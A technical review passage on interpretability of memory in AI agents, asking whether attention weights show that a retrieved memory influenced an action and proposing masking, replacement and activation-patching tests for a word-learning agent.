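| HCAM | Whether the first chunk was relevant | Objects in view |

Wang and colleagues' comparisons could have failed too, but they test whether the agent uses its summary at all, not whether it picks out a particular experience.

ReLIC has the cleanest design for testing whether agents retrieve the relevant past experience, but HCAM has better measurements. A stronger study would apply ReLIC's design to many histories and report how much attention weight the requested object gained in each one.

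## Does a high attention weight mean the memory influenced the action?

ReLIC's attention changed with the requested object, but the weights do not show whether the agent used the memories it attended to. To show that a memory influenced an action, an analyst has to establish three separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent gave the memory a high weight | The attention weight |
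| The memory's content entered the computation | The size and direction of what the read took from it |
| The action depended on the memory | A different action when the memory is missing or altered |

The 2021 analysis of HCAM measured only attention weights. A memory can have a high weight but contribute almost nothing to the read, and even one that contributes a lot may not affect the action.

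### What a weight leaves out

A memory's contribution to a read depends on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Suppose one memory has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2. The first contributes a vector of length 0.06, and the second contributes one of length 0.40, which is almost seven times as long even though the second memory has a third of the weight.

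Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in the language model BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to the marker that separates two paragraphs, but that changing those weights hardly affects its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its contribution was small. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Weights are therefore most misleading for a few special items, though the vectors of other items also vary in length.

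Direction also matters, because contributions can cancel. Suppose one item has a weight of 0.5 and a value of +2, a second has a weight of 0.4 and a value of −2, and the remaining weight goes to an item with a value of 0. The first two items contribute +1.0 and −0.8, so the read returns 0.2. Both have a large effect on the result, but in opposite directions.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

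contribution = weight × (length of value ÷ length of output) × cosine of the angle between them

In the example, the contributions are 5 and −4. Like attention weights, they sum to 1, but they can be negative.

In one language model, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in these contributions. When the first item in each text was excluded, they explained 44.9%, and weight and direction together explained 83.4%. These figures only describe how the three factors vary. To test whether the combined measure is a better guide to what matters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the items that each measure ranked highest and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. In all four language models they tested, the combined measure was best at finding the important items and raw attention weights were worst.

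### Attention sinks

An attention sink is an item that receives a lot of attention whatever the query but contributes little content. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes sinks to the fact that a head must put its weight somewhere even when no item is relevant, so the model puts the surplus on an item whose value vector is close to zero. ReLIC's null item addresses the same problem.

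This works because the output of a read cannot be longer than the weighted sum of the values' lengths, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains. If 90% of the weight is on a value of length 0.1 and the rest is on values of length 2, the output's length is at most 0.09 + 0.20, or 0.29. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that values at sinks were typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

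Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, examined sinks in models that answer questions about images. They counted an image patch as a sink if it had at least 100 times the average attention weight and lay outside the object being asked about. In four of the models, sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image in the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of that layer's attention output. When they altered the keys of these patches so that the patches no longer attracted high attention, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

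Copying only the key from the models' existing text sink onto eight random image patches also created sinks. Those patches then received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image, even though they were no more relevant to the question than before.

Some sinks do affect a model's output, though. In the Gemma-4 models, most layers can attend only to nearby items and often cannot reach the sink in the text. A few image patches act as sinks instead, but their value vectors have ordinary lengths, and removing them changed the models' outputs. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output. Attention weights alone do not distinguish sinks that affect the output from those with a negligible effect.

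Even a short value may serve a purpose. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first item's values tend to point slightly away from those of the other items, and that shrinking these values towards zero steadily worsened the model's predictions. They suggest that the first item cancels the combined effect of many small, unneeded weights. The results on images are consistent with this, because removing the image sinks sent their attention back to the sink in the text, which could cancel this effect instead.

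Sinks matter for HCAM because the 2021 analysis examined the first chunk in memory, and language models often use the first item as a sink. A sink's weight can also depend on the query. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes heads that select a near-zero value only for inputs that need no update. If the agent had learned to use its oldest chunk this way, that chunk could gain weight in test 4 only because nothing else matched the query.

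Attention sinks are probably not the main explanation, because the first chunk's average weight was low for a sink. But some chunks in the lowest layer had far larger weights in several phases, and those chunks could well be sinks.

### What a chunk contributes in HCAM

In HCAM, the size of a chunk's contribution is its relevance multiplied by the length of the detailed result vector that the heads return from it. Lampinen and colleagues report the relevance but not the length. Leaving out the length would matter less when comparing two tests of ordinary attention, because a stored item has the same value in both, so doubling its weight doubles the size of its contribution.

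HCAM lacks this guarantee, although the chunk itself stays the same. The heads compute new weights for the 16 steps inside the chunk at every read, so the detailed result depends on the query. Suppose one head's 16 values are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. The result has length 1 if the head puts all its weight on one step, but √(16 × (1/16)²) = 0.25 if it spreads its weight equally.

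The following made-up cases have the same chunk relevance in each test but differ in how the head attends inside the chunk.

| Case | Test | Relevance | Length of detailed result | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focuses on one step in test 4 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| Focuses on one step in test 4 | 4 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.080 |
| Focuses on one step in test 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.060 |
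| Focuses on one step in test 3 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.020 |

A plot of chunk relevance would look the same in both cases, even though the contribution rises more than fivefold from test 3 to test 4 in the first and falls by two-thirds in the second. The first case seems more likely, since an agent looking for one name has reason to focus on the step where it heard that name. If so, the published plot understates the change. But this is a guess, because the 2021 analysis did not examine attention within chunks.

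A chunk could also be a sink because of how the heads read it. Gradients do not flow back into the memory, so training cannot shorten a stored vector, but it does adjust the maps that turn stored vectors into values. A layer could therefore learn to extract almost nothing from certain chunks. If a chunk gets 15 times the average weight, it might be the layer's main source of information, or attending to it might be how the layer retrieves very little.

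The layer has few other ways to weaken a read from memory. If it spread its weight equally over 25 chunks and kept 16 of them, those 16 would still hold 64% of the total weight.

### From the read to the action

The layer adds the read to its own input, which already contains the current view and whatever earlier layers retrieved. Adding a read of length 0.4 to an input of length 10 changes the input only slightly, but that can be enough to change the action if the agent is nearly undecided.

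Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest score, and "turn left" scores 2.0 while "turn right" scores 1.9. A memory that adds 0.2 to "turn right" changes the action, but a memory that adds 2 to "turn left" does not, even though its contribution is ten times as large.

The agent also uses its memory to estimate future reward and to reconstruct the current image and words. A read might help with either of these but have little effect on where the agent walks, as in the key-and-door task.

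An agent may also retrieve a memory many steps before the action it influences. It might read the name at the start of test 4, recognise the football, and walk towards it for the next 20 steps. It can keep track of its target by attending to its own recent steps, so the weight on learn 1 may be low when it lifts the football, even though that memory determined the action. The weight at one moment, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether the memory influenced the action.

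### The error in the local attention window

The agent could also have gotten the name itself from recent steps, because the agent used in the attention analysis had a longer local attention window than intended. Lampinen and colleagues warn that this could have affected their supplementary results, particularly in word learning.

The same error affected the dances and a colour-matching task taken from Hung and colleagues, but correcting it made little difference in those tasks. Correcting it did lower the scores in word learning, but after longer training the corrected agents still scored above chance on two of the three original, harder tests. Their scores were still rising, and they did fairly well on one of the tests.

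The window could carry information from learn 1 to later steps even if it did not reach back that far. Each of the four layers attends to recent steps, using the output of the layer below. If every layer can attend W steps back, the second layer can read a vector from W steps ago that contains information the first layer collected from W steps before that. Information can therefore travel up to 4W steps through the four layers. A super-episode that fills 25 chunks lasts about 400 steps, so a window of about 100 steps would in principle be enough to carry a name from learn 1 to test 4. The plotted weights would not show this because they cover only the external memory.

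The agent may not have been able to use this route well. The TransformerXL agent could attend to 256 additional past steps in each of its four layers, which gave it a theoretical reach of about 1,000 steps, but it did little better than guessing on the same kind of test in the first version of the paper. So the window alone probably did not carry the name, though it may have helped alongside the external memory. For example, the agent might have read a name from memory once and then passed it along through the window.

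Attention to the first chunk still changed between the tests, but the error makes this weaker evidence that the change explains the agent's success, because the agent had more than one way to access past information. Repeating the analysis with a corrected agent would show whether the pattern depends on the long window.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing have debated a similar question. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention in networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

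The other measures were gradients, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each word, and the effect of removing words one at a time. With networks that read the text through a bidirectional LSTM, agreement was modest. On film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65.

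Jain and Wallace also changed the weights directly. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to the word "waste", but they found other weights that favoured "was" and gave essentially the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The difference between the two kinds of network suggests a reason. A bidirectional LSTM mixes information from the whole text before attention begins, so the vector at "was" may also contain information about "waste". HCAM's higher layers have a milder form of this problem because their stored vectors also include information from neighbouring steps.

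Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the experiments with altered weights. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights without asking whether any trained network would produce the replacements. They also chose new weights separately for each text. A film review in the data has 179 words on average, and the network reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can provide *an* explanation, even if it is not the only possible one.

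They also checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks that gave every word the same weight. For sorting news articles, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". For identifying diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention helped on that task.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simple network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the LSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. The LSTM's weights evidently contained useful information about which words mattered. They then trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the originals using different attention weights. This succeeded, but on three of four tasks the new weights were much less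 useful to the simple network.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter were convinced by the evidence that attention weights agree only weakly with gradients and with the effects of removing words. This evidence matters most for an agent with memory, because whether a memory influenced an action depends on what the agent would have done without it, and attention weights in these networks were only a rough guide to what happened when a word was removed. Wiegreffe and Pinter also show that learned weights are far from arbitrary, so the weights are a good way to choose which memories to test.

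*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as still contested and notes that most earlier work used text classifiers. It tests models that generate text by redirecting 16% to 24% of their attention and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally work better than attention alone. Much recent work, including that of Cunningham and Muça Cirone, treats the attention weight as one factor in an explanation and tries to measure the others.

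### Agents built to be readable

Researchers can also design an agent so that its attention is easier to interpret. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari-playing agent with attention as a bottleneck that information must pass through to reach the part of the network that chooses actions. A vision network turns each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations, and four attention heads each return one weighted sum over all 540 locations. The LSTM that chooses actions receives these four sums but not the grid.

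If a location has no weight in any head, its vector cannot affect the next action. These weights are a stronger basis for interpretation than HCAM's because the current frame can affect the action only through the attention heads. The agents still scored well. Their median score over 57 games was 407% of the human level, compared with 285% for an agent without the bottleneck.

Mott and colleagues also checked that the attention maps matched what the agent responded to. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, they pasted a fish into the picture where and when none would normally appear. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. The fish was only an image, so it survived, and the agent turned back and fired again. They also blurred one part of a frame at a time and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. The areas where blurring changed the choice most corresponded well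 with the attention maps. Scores held up when they set the lowest attention weights to zero.

The blurring showed that in *Ms. Pacman*, one head mainly affected the choice of action, while another, which attended to paths further ahead, mainly affected the estimate of future reward. Attention in the second head could therefore look like planning but have little effect on the next move.

Even with a bottleneck, there is some uncertainty about what influenced the action. The vision network has memory and combines neighbouring parts of the picture, so the vector at one location may describe something from elsewhere in the picture or from an earlier frame. The action can also depend on what the LSTM read several frames ago. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

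*Attention or memory?* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2020) gives an example of an attention pattern that suggests too simple an explanation. The agent moves through a T-shaped maze in a figure of eight, collecting rewards on alternating sides, and attends to its last 32 observations. All four attention heads gave high weight to the moment when it first saw the most recent reward. The obvious explanation is that the agent remembers where the last reward was and goes to the other side.

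That memory did seem to matter, because the agent chose sides at random once the reward had dropped out of its 32-step window. But it was not enough for the trained agent, which could not solve the task when Bramlage and Cortese replaced all the other observations in the window with random ones. Two of the heads had also attended to moments in the central corridor, which may have helped the agent work out where it was. The random observations might also have confused the agent because they were unlike anything in training. Agents trained with random observations from the start did eventually learn the task, possibly by using the time since the last reward.

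HCAM falls between these designs. Its current view and recent steps reach the policy without passing through the external memory. The memory is much closer to being a bottleneck for events far beyond the local attention window, although the configuration error weakened that bottleneck.

### What the weights can rule out

HCAM's weights allow one firm conclusion about influence. If a chunk is not among the k chunks with the highest relevance, the layer does not read it, so its content contributes nothing to that layer's read at that step, however large its value vectors are.

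A researcher would need the ranking at every step to use this, but the 2021 plots show averages. A chunk with a low average weight over a phase may still have been in the top 16 at the one step that mattered.

The rule also excludes little when k is large. With 25 chunks in memory and k at 16, it excludes nine in each layer, and with 16 chunks or fewer it excludes none. An agent with k at 4 would exclude 21 of 25, and its weights would be much more informative. Lampinen and colleagues found that HCAM could learn the dances and a task with hidden objects fairly well with k at 4, and the shorter versions even with k at 1. However, they trained only one agent for each setting and did not include word learning in the comparison.

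An excluded chunk can still have an indirect effect, because its summary is included in the softmax, which lowers the weights of the chunks that the layer reads.

The agent may also get the memory's content another way. A different layer may read it, the same layer may have read it a few steps earlier, or a later chunk may contain a copy. For instance, when the agent looked up a name in test 1, its lowest layer could add that name to the input of the layer above, which then stored it in a new chunk.

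## How can interventions show that the agent uses what it attends to?

A researcher can test whether a memory affects what an agent does by changing that memory, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

### Three interventions

Suppose the agent has to pick up a "dax", which means a football, and it gives a high attention weight to its memory of learning that word. The researcher could intervene in three ways.

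| Intervention | What the researcher does | Question | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Blocks access to the memory | Does the agent need it? | The agent can only guess |
| Allowing only that memory | Blocks or scrambles all the others | Is it enough? | The agent still lifts the football |
| Replacement | Changes the memory so that "dax" goes with the teddy bear | Does the action follow the content? | The agent lifts the teddy bear |

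The first two can be hard to interpret when the agent fails. After masking, the agent may fail because it has lost the name or because the mask disturbed something else. If it fails with only one memory left, that memory may not be enough, or the agent may not cope with such an unusual situation. Bramlage and Cortese faced the second problem when they replaced all but one of the observations in their agent's window with random ones.

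Replacement allows a more specific prediction. A damaged agent may lift the wrong object, but there is no particular reason to expect it to choose the teddy bear over the vase. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the same principle to language models that write down intermediate steps before answering, using only tasks in which each edit to those steps implies one particular answer.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports a test that replaced part of an agent's current observation. The researchers took an early and a late moment from each episode and swapped the 12 numbers describing the agent's inventory, leaving the rest of each observation unchanged. The predicted results occurred in 89.06% of 10,000 episodes. Wang, Xue and colleagues ran a similar test on memory by swapping in a summary from another task.

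### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's internal activations with activations from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs a language model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite some activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

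The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the patch changes what the model represents about the landmark but not about the language or grammar. Setting the same activations to zero would remove information about all three. HCAM's memory consists of saved activations, so replacing one stored chunk with a chunk from another run is a form of activation patching.

Patching can go in two directions. In *noising*, the researcher tests whether the original activations are necessary by putting activations from an altered run into a normal one and seeing what behavior is lost. In *denoising*, they test whether the normal activations are sufficient by putting them into an altered run and seeing what behavior returns. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the same distinction.

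Noising and denoising can give different results. If two memories each contain the name of the football and either is enough, noising one has no effect because the agent can use the other, but denoising either one restores the right choice. If the agent needs both memories, noising either one makes it fail, and denoising only one doesn't help. Heimersheim and Nanda compare these cases to OR and AND gates.

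Results also depend on the altered input and on how the researcher measures the effect. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn that changing the measure can reverse which parts of a network look important. They recommend trying several kinds of altered input, reporting how much the results vary, and running the method on baselines where it should find nothing. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare.

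### Masking the heads that read memory

In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents use the memories they attend to. The agents, built on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, worked in two text-based environments, doing household tasks in ALFWorld and simple science experiments in ScienceWorld. For each task, the agent's prompt included a record of a successful attempt at a similar task.

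They first looked for the attention heads that read this record. They collected tasks that the agent failed without the record and solved with it. For each one, another language model compared the two attempts, identified the step that made the difference, and marked the passage in the record that supported it. The researchers then scored every head by its attention to that passage just before the step:

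head score = sum, over all examples, of the attention weights from the prompt's last token to the tokens of the needed passage

Only a few heads had high scores, mostly in the middle layers. The researchers masked the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen and the five highest-scoring in Llama. For comparison, they masked the same number of randomly chosen heads.

The table shows how much the agents gained from the retrieved record before any masking. The scores are average task rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. The agents without the record had a fixed example in their prompt instead.

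| Model and environment | Without record | With record | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 45.52 | 70.90 | 25.38 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 29.38 | 67.69 | 38.31 |
| Llama, ALFWorld | 1.49 | 26.12 | 24.63 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 34.97 | 76.18 | 41.21 |

Masking the high-scoring heads removed most of this gain, while masking random heads had only a minor effect.

In a second test, on Qwen, they divided each record into segments, one per step of the earlier attempt. They ranked the segments by the highest attention each received at any step and removed either the top 20% or the bottom 20%. Performance dropped clearly without the top segments and changed little without the bottom ones.

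### Why a segment's score depends on its length

The prompt grows as the agent works, which leaves less attention for each token. Hong and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by the prompt's length:

segment score = n × (total attention to the segment's tokens, averaged over the chosen heads)

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The correction resembles relative attention in HCAM, but a chunk in HCAM is a single item with one weight, while a segment contains many tokens. If attention is uniform, every token has a weight of 1/n, so a segment with m tokens has a total of m/n. Its score is then

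n × m/n = m

Uniform attention therefore gives a segment a score equal to its token count, not 1. A segment of 60 tokens scores 60 even if the agent has no preference for it. A segment of 20 tokens that gets 2.5 times the uniform attention scores only 50, so it ranks lower. Dividing the score by m would fix this.

The researchers counted only the agent's thoughts and actions, not its observations, because observations vary so much in length. This makes differences in length less of a problem, but the top 20% of segments may still have been longer than the bottom 20%, so removing them may also have removed more text.

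### How good were the controls?

Masking five or ten random heads does not cause the large drop, so the number of heads masked cannot explain it alone. But random heads may not be a close match for the highest-scoring ones. Qwen's top five are all in layers 17 and 19, and Llama's are in layers 13 and 14, while random heads would usually be spread over the whole network. A better control would mask other heads in those same layers, chosen because they attend just as strongly to something else, such as the current observation.

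The high-scoring heads may also help the model copy information from anywhere in its prompt, not just from the retrieved record. If so, masking them would hurt an agent without the record too. Masking the same heads in the agent that had only the fixed example would test this, but the researchers do not report doing so.

On ALFWorld, the heads seem to have been chosen using some of the same tasks on which the agents were tested, because the scores reported for that stage match the final test scores. The effect of masking might therefore be smaller on new tasks. The percentages correspond to 134 tasks, of which Qwen solved 95 with the record. The 95% interval for that score is about ±8 points, so a small effect from masking random heads could be noise.

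The segment test has a different weakness, because some segments are more useful than others. In one successful run that Hong and colleagues examined, the segments with little attention mostly described exploratory moves, such as walking to another part of the room. Removing the step in which the earlier agent heated the mug would probably do more harm than removing one of these moves, whatever the attention weights were. So the test shows that attention can identify useful memories, but not that the agent used a segment when it attended to it.

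One could test that by blocking the same segment at different times. In one run, the researcher would block it only at steps where it normally gets a high weight, and in another, at the same number of steps where its weight is normally low. The blocked content would be the same in both runs, as in HCAM's within-episode control. If high attention indicates use, blocking the segment should hurt performance more in the first run.

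### Attending to the right memory and still failing

Hong and colleagues sorted the agents' failures into three types by comparing the segment the agent needed with the segments it attended to.

- *Attended but wrong*: the agent attended to the right segment but chose the wrong action. In one example it had to heat a mug, and it attended to the step in which the earlier agent had done so. It then tried to open the microwave, which was unnecessary.
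- *Missed relevant memory*: the agent did not attend to the segment it needed. One agent followed the record closely for two steps, then lost track of it just before it had to put bread on a countertop.
- *Distracted by irrelevant memory*: other segments drew high attention. An agent that should have picked up a bar of soap went to the sink instead, as in another segment that had more weight than the right one.

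The first type shows most clearly why attention to the right memory does not establish that the agent used it correctly. The memory may still have influenced the agent. The segment about the mug contained misleading wording about opening the microwave, and the agent may have followed it too closely.

The boundaries between the failure types are not sharp. A segment counted as highly attended if its score was more than 1.5 times the average at that step and more than half the highest score in the whole run. In one ScienceWorld example, the needed segment had the highest score at that step, 242.5. A neighbouring segment scored 208.4, just above the second threshold of 203.9, so the rules classified the failure as distraction. If the neighbour had scored five points less, the rules would have classified the failure as attended but wrong. A language model made the final classification and was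 told to use its own judgment in unclear cases.

After the researchers had a language model correct the segment about the mug, the agent attended to the corrected segment at the decisive step and heated the mug. This resembles a replacement test, but the agent also took a different route, and the decisive step came at step 22 instead of step 3. The method kept an edit only if the agent succeeded or did considerably better, which makes the successful examples less informative. The instructions for such edits also called for an explicit note saying what the agent must do, so some edits added a command as well as correcting the memory.

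Editing memories in this way helped on new tasks. Qwen's ALFWorld score rose from 70.90 to 81.34, while a version that edited without attention scores reached 77.61. The two versions differed by five tasks out of 134, though the gap was larger in some other settings. The version without attention scores also skipped the second stage of editing, so the gap may not come from the scores alone. Running the second stage with shuffled attention scores would have shown how much the scores themselves contributed.

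### Replacing what an agent has stored

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the stored experience of four kinds of language-model agent. Some of this experience consisted of raw step-by-step records of earlier attempts, and some was condensed into general advice. They removed its content but kept its heading, or replaced it with experience from unrelated tasks. They also shuffled the steps of raw records and replaced advice with meaningless symbols.

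Emptying or replacing raw records greatly reduced performance in most tasks, but changing the advice usually made little difference. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of the advice.

One result from Zhao and colleagues shows how masking alone can mislead. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, they tested an agent that had only condensed advice. When they removed the advice completely, its success rate fell in all four groups of tasks, which on its own would suggest that the agent used the advice. But when they replaced the advice with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols, the success rate barely fell and sometimes rose slightly. The agent evidently benefited from having some text, but not much from its content.

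An agent may also ignore a memory because it can already answer without it. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 100 questions from each of two sets that require combining several facts. It answered 62 questions from the first set and 48 from the second correctly with intact memory, and 63 and 47 with irrelevant raw records. They attribute the similar scores to knowledge from the model's training. The word-learning task avoids this problem because the names change in every episode.

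Some of the altered advice contained labels with the word "CORRUPTED", so a model might have detected the changes and ignored the text. To avoid this problem, *HiMPO* (2026), which studies how to train agents to write useful memories, substitutes plausible but wrong passages without such labels.

*MemHarness* (2026) changes the agent's current observation instead of the memory. It alters one fact so that the memory no longer applies, while keeping the style, names and length the same. This tests whether the agent can tell when a memory is relevant, rather than whether it follows the memory's content.

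### A proposed test for the word-learning agent

Lampinen and colleagues did not run the test proposed here. They have released the HCAM attention module and the word-learning tasks, so other researchers could train an agent and try it. The agent should have the corrected local attention window.

The researcher would save the agent's state just before test 4 and start several copies from it, as in the copied-state control. Each copy would get the instruction "Pick up a dax" in the same room, with the football, teddy bear and vase from learn 1. Suppose the football is the dax and the teddy bear is the blicket.

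The first part of the test masks chunks of memory in copies of the agent. One copy has its full memory, one cannot read the chunk from learn 1, and one cannot read the chunk from learn 2. The learn 2 chunk is a good control because it also contains three new names but is irrelevant to the question. Because it may have a lower attention weight than the learn 1 chunk, a fourth copy should lose an irrelevant chunk with about the same weight as the learn 1 chunk. The mask has to cover all four layers for the whole of test 4. If a learn phase continues into a second chunk, the mask should cover that chunk too.

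A chunk in HCAM can be masked before or after the softmax. Masking it before the softmax shifts its weight to the other chunks. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, masking the first chunk this way raises the second chunk's weight from 0.22 to 0.58. If the second chunk contains other names, the agent might fail because those names now have more influence. Masking the first chunk's contribution after the softmax is the better choice here because it leaves the other weights in that layer unchanged, although it makes the total read smaller.

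If the agent normally succeeds 93% of the time and depends entirely on the learn 1 chunk, masking that chunk should reduce its success to about 33%, while masking other chunks should have little effect. The researcher should then repeat the test with a word and objects from learn 2, which should reverse the effects of masking the two learn phases. If masking simply impaired the agent in general, that could not easily explain both results.

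The second part is replacement. The researcher can't simply exchange the two names inside a stored vector, because the agent has already combined the words with the image. Instead, they could record the learn phase again:

1. Play the original images from learn 1 to the agent, starting with an empty memory and ignoring the actions it chooses.
2. Exchange two of the names, so that the agent receives "This is a blicket" at the football and "This is a dax" at the teddy bear.
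3. Save the chunk and summary that each layer stores.
4. Put them in place of the originals just before test 4, and ask for a dax.

If the agent follows the names in this chunk, it should now lift the teddy bear. A 93% success rate would result if the agent knew the answer 89.5% of the time and otherwise guessed among the three objects. On that assumption, it should lift the teddy bear about 93% of the time after the swap, and the football and the vase about 3.5% each. An agent that was confused by the swap would choose each object about a third of the time.

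Two controls would show whether inserting a chunk is itself disruptive. A new recording with the original names should change nothing, and neither should exchanging two names in learn 2. The researcher could also swap the chunk in one layer at a time to find out which of the four layers in the 2021 plot affect the choice.

To test whether learn 1 is enough, the researcher can replace every other chunk in memory with chunks from another super-episode, in which the agent never encountered a dax. This is better than deleting the other chunks, because the softmax would give a single remaining chunk a weight of 1 whatever the query was. The agent would still have its local attention window, so that window must not contain the name either.

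### Reading the results

The table lists the most informative combinations. "Guesses" means that the agent chooses correctly about a third of the time.

| Learn 1 masked | Learn 2 masked | Names swapped in learn 1 | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | Succeeds | Lifts the teddy bear | The agent needs the chunk and follows the names in it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Lifts the teddy bear | The agent follows the chunk but has another source when it is missing |
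| Succeeds | Succeeds | Lifts the football | The agent gets the name from somewhere else |
| Guesses | Succeeds | Lifts the football | The agent needs something in the chunk other than these names |
| Guesses | Succeeds | Chooses inconsistently | The new names conflict with another memory, or the inserted chunk confuses the agent |
| Guesses | Guesses | Lifts the teddy bear | Masking is too disruptive to interpret, but the action does follow the names |

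Real results would probably be less clear. If the agent lifted the teddy bear 60% of the time and the football 35%, it might be relying on the chunk in some super-episodes and on another memory in others. The researcher could check whether the chunk's attention weight before the swap was higher in the super-episodes where the agent later chose the teddy bear. That would connect the size of the weight to the chunk's influence on the action, which neither masking nor replacement does alone.

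### When the same information is stored twice

The result in the third row would be disappointing but is quite possible, because the memory of test 1 may be enough for test 4 if both tests required the same word.

The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing super-episodes in which the vase was the target in test 1. That test gives the agent no new evidence about which of the other two objects is the dax. But while looking for the vase, the agent may have retrieved all three names and stored them again.

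*From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of transformers that learn new tasks from stored experience, suggests that memories can contain useful intermediate computations as well as a record of what happened. If so, replacing the learn 1 chunk may leave a copy of the original names elsewhere, and the replacement may contain more than name-object pairings.

A researcher can look for copies by masking learn 1 and test 1 separately and then together. If success is 90% without learn 1, 91% without test 1 and 33% without both, then either memory is enough, and masking only one would wrongly make it look unused. The researcher could also record everything from learn 1 through test 1 again with the names exchanged, and replace all those chunks at once.

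A network can also compensate during the test. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over part of a task when another head stops working. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A head may therefore contribute a lot even if masking causes only a small drop.

### Inputs unlike those in training

An agent may fail after an intervention because it has never encountered anything like the altered memory. Setting a stored vector to zero carries this risk, as *reward-lens* points out. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends altering a prompt by replacing words with similar ones, and gives tentative evidence that some other methods make models behave abnormally.

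Recording the learn phase again follows the same principle. The exchanged names come from the same environment, and the agent could have stored the resulting chunk in an ordinary episode. But the later chunks still come from a history with the original names, so the memory as a whole may be inconsistent. The new recording with unchanged names would not reveal this problem, but exchanging names in learn 2 might, because it creates a similar inconsistency that is irrelevant to the question.

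Researchers should also check that an altered agent can still carry out simple instructions. If it can't "lift the rocket" after losing the learn 1 chunk, the mask has damaged more than the agent's memory of the dax. They should count runs in which the agent lifts nothing separately from runs in which it lifts the wrong object.

### Actions that change what the agent sees next

Altered copies of the agent soon diverge, as copies with different instructions would. *Project Ariadne* (2026) alters single steps in the reasoning of language-model agents, reruns the agent from the altered step, and notes that all later steps may change as well.

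The final choice is still a valid measure, because the intervention caused the whole sequence, but the result is harder to explain. For example, an agent that turns the wrong way may see the vase first and run out of time before it finds the football. The same problem affects the tests by Hong and colleagues. If removing a segment leads to one early mistake, the agent may fail much later, so the final reward does not show which action depended on the segment.

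The researcher could therefore also measure the agent's preference before the copies diverge. They could show every copy the same still image, with the football on the left and the teddy bear on the right, and ignore its actions for a few steps while it reads from memory. They would then calculate

preference = log(probability of turning left) − log(probability of turning right)

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer logit differences to probabilities or success rates because logit differences can show partial effects. For an agent with only two possible actions, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 increases the probability of turning left from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 increases that probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

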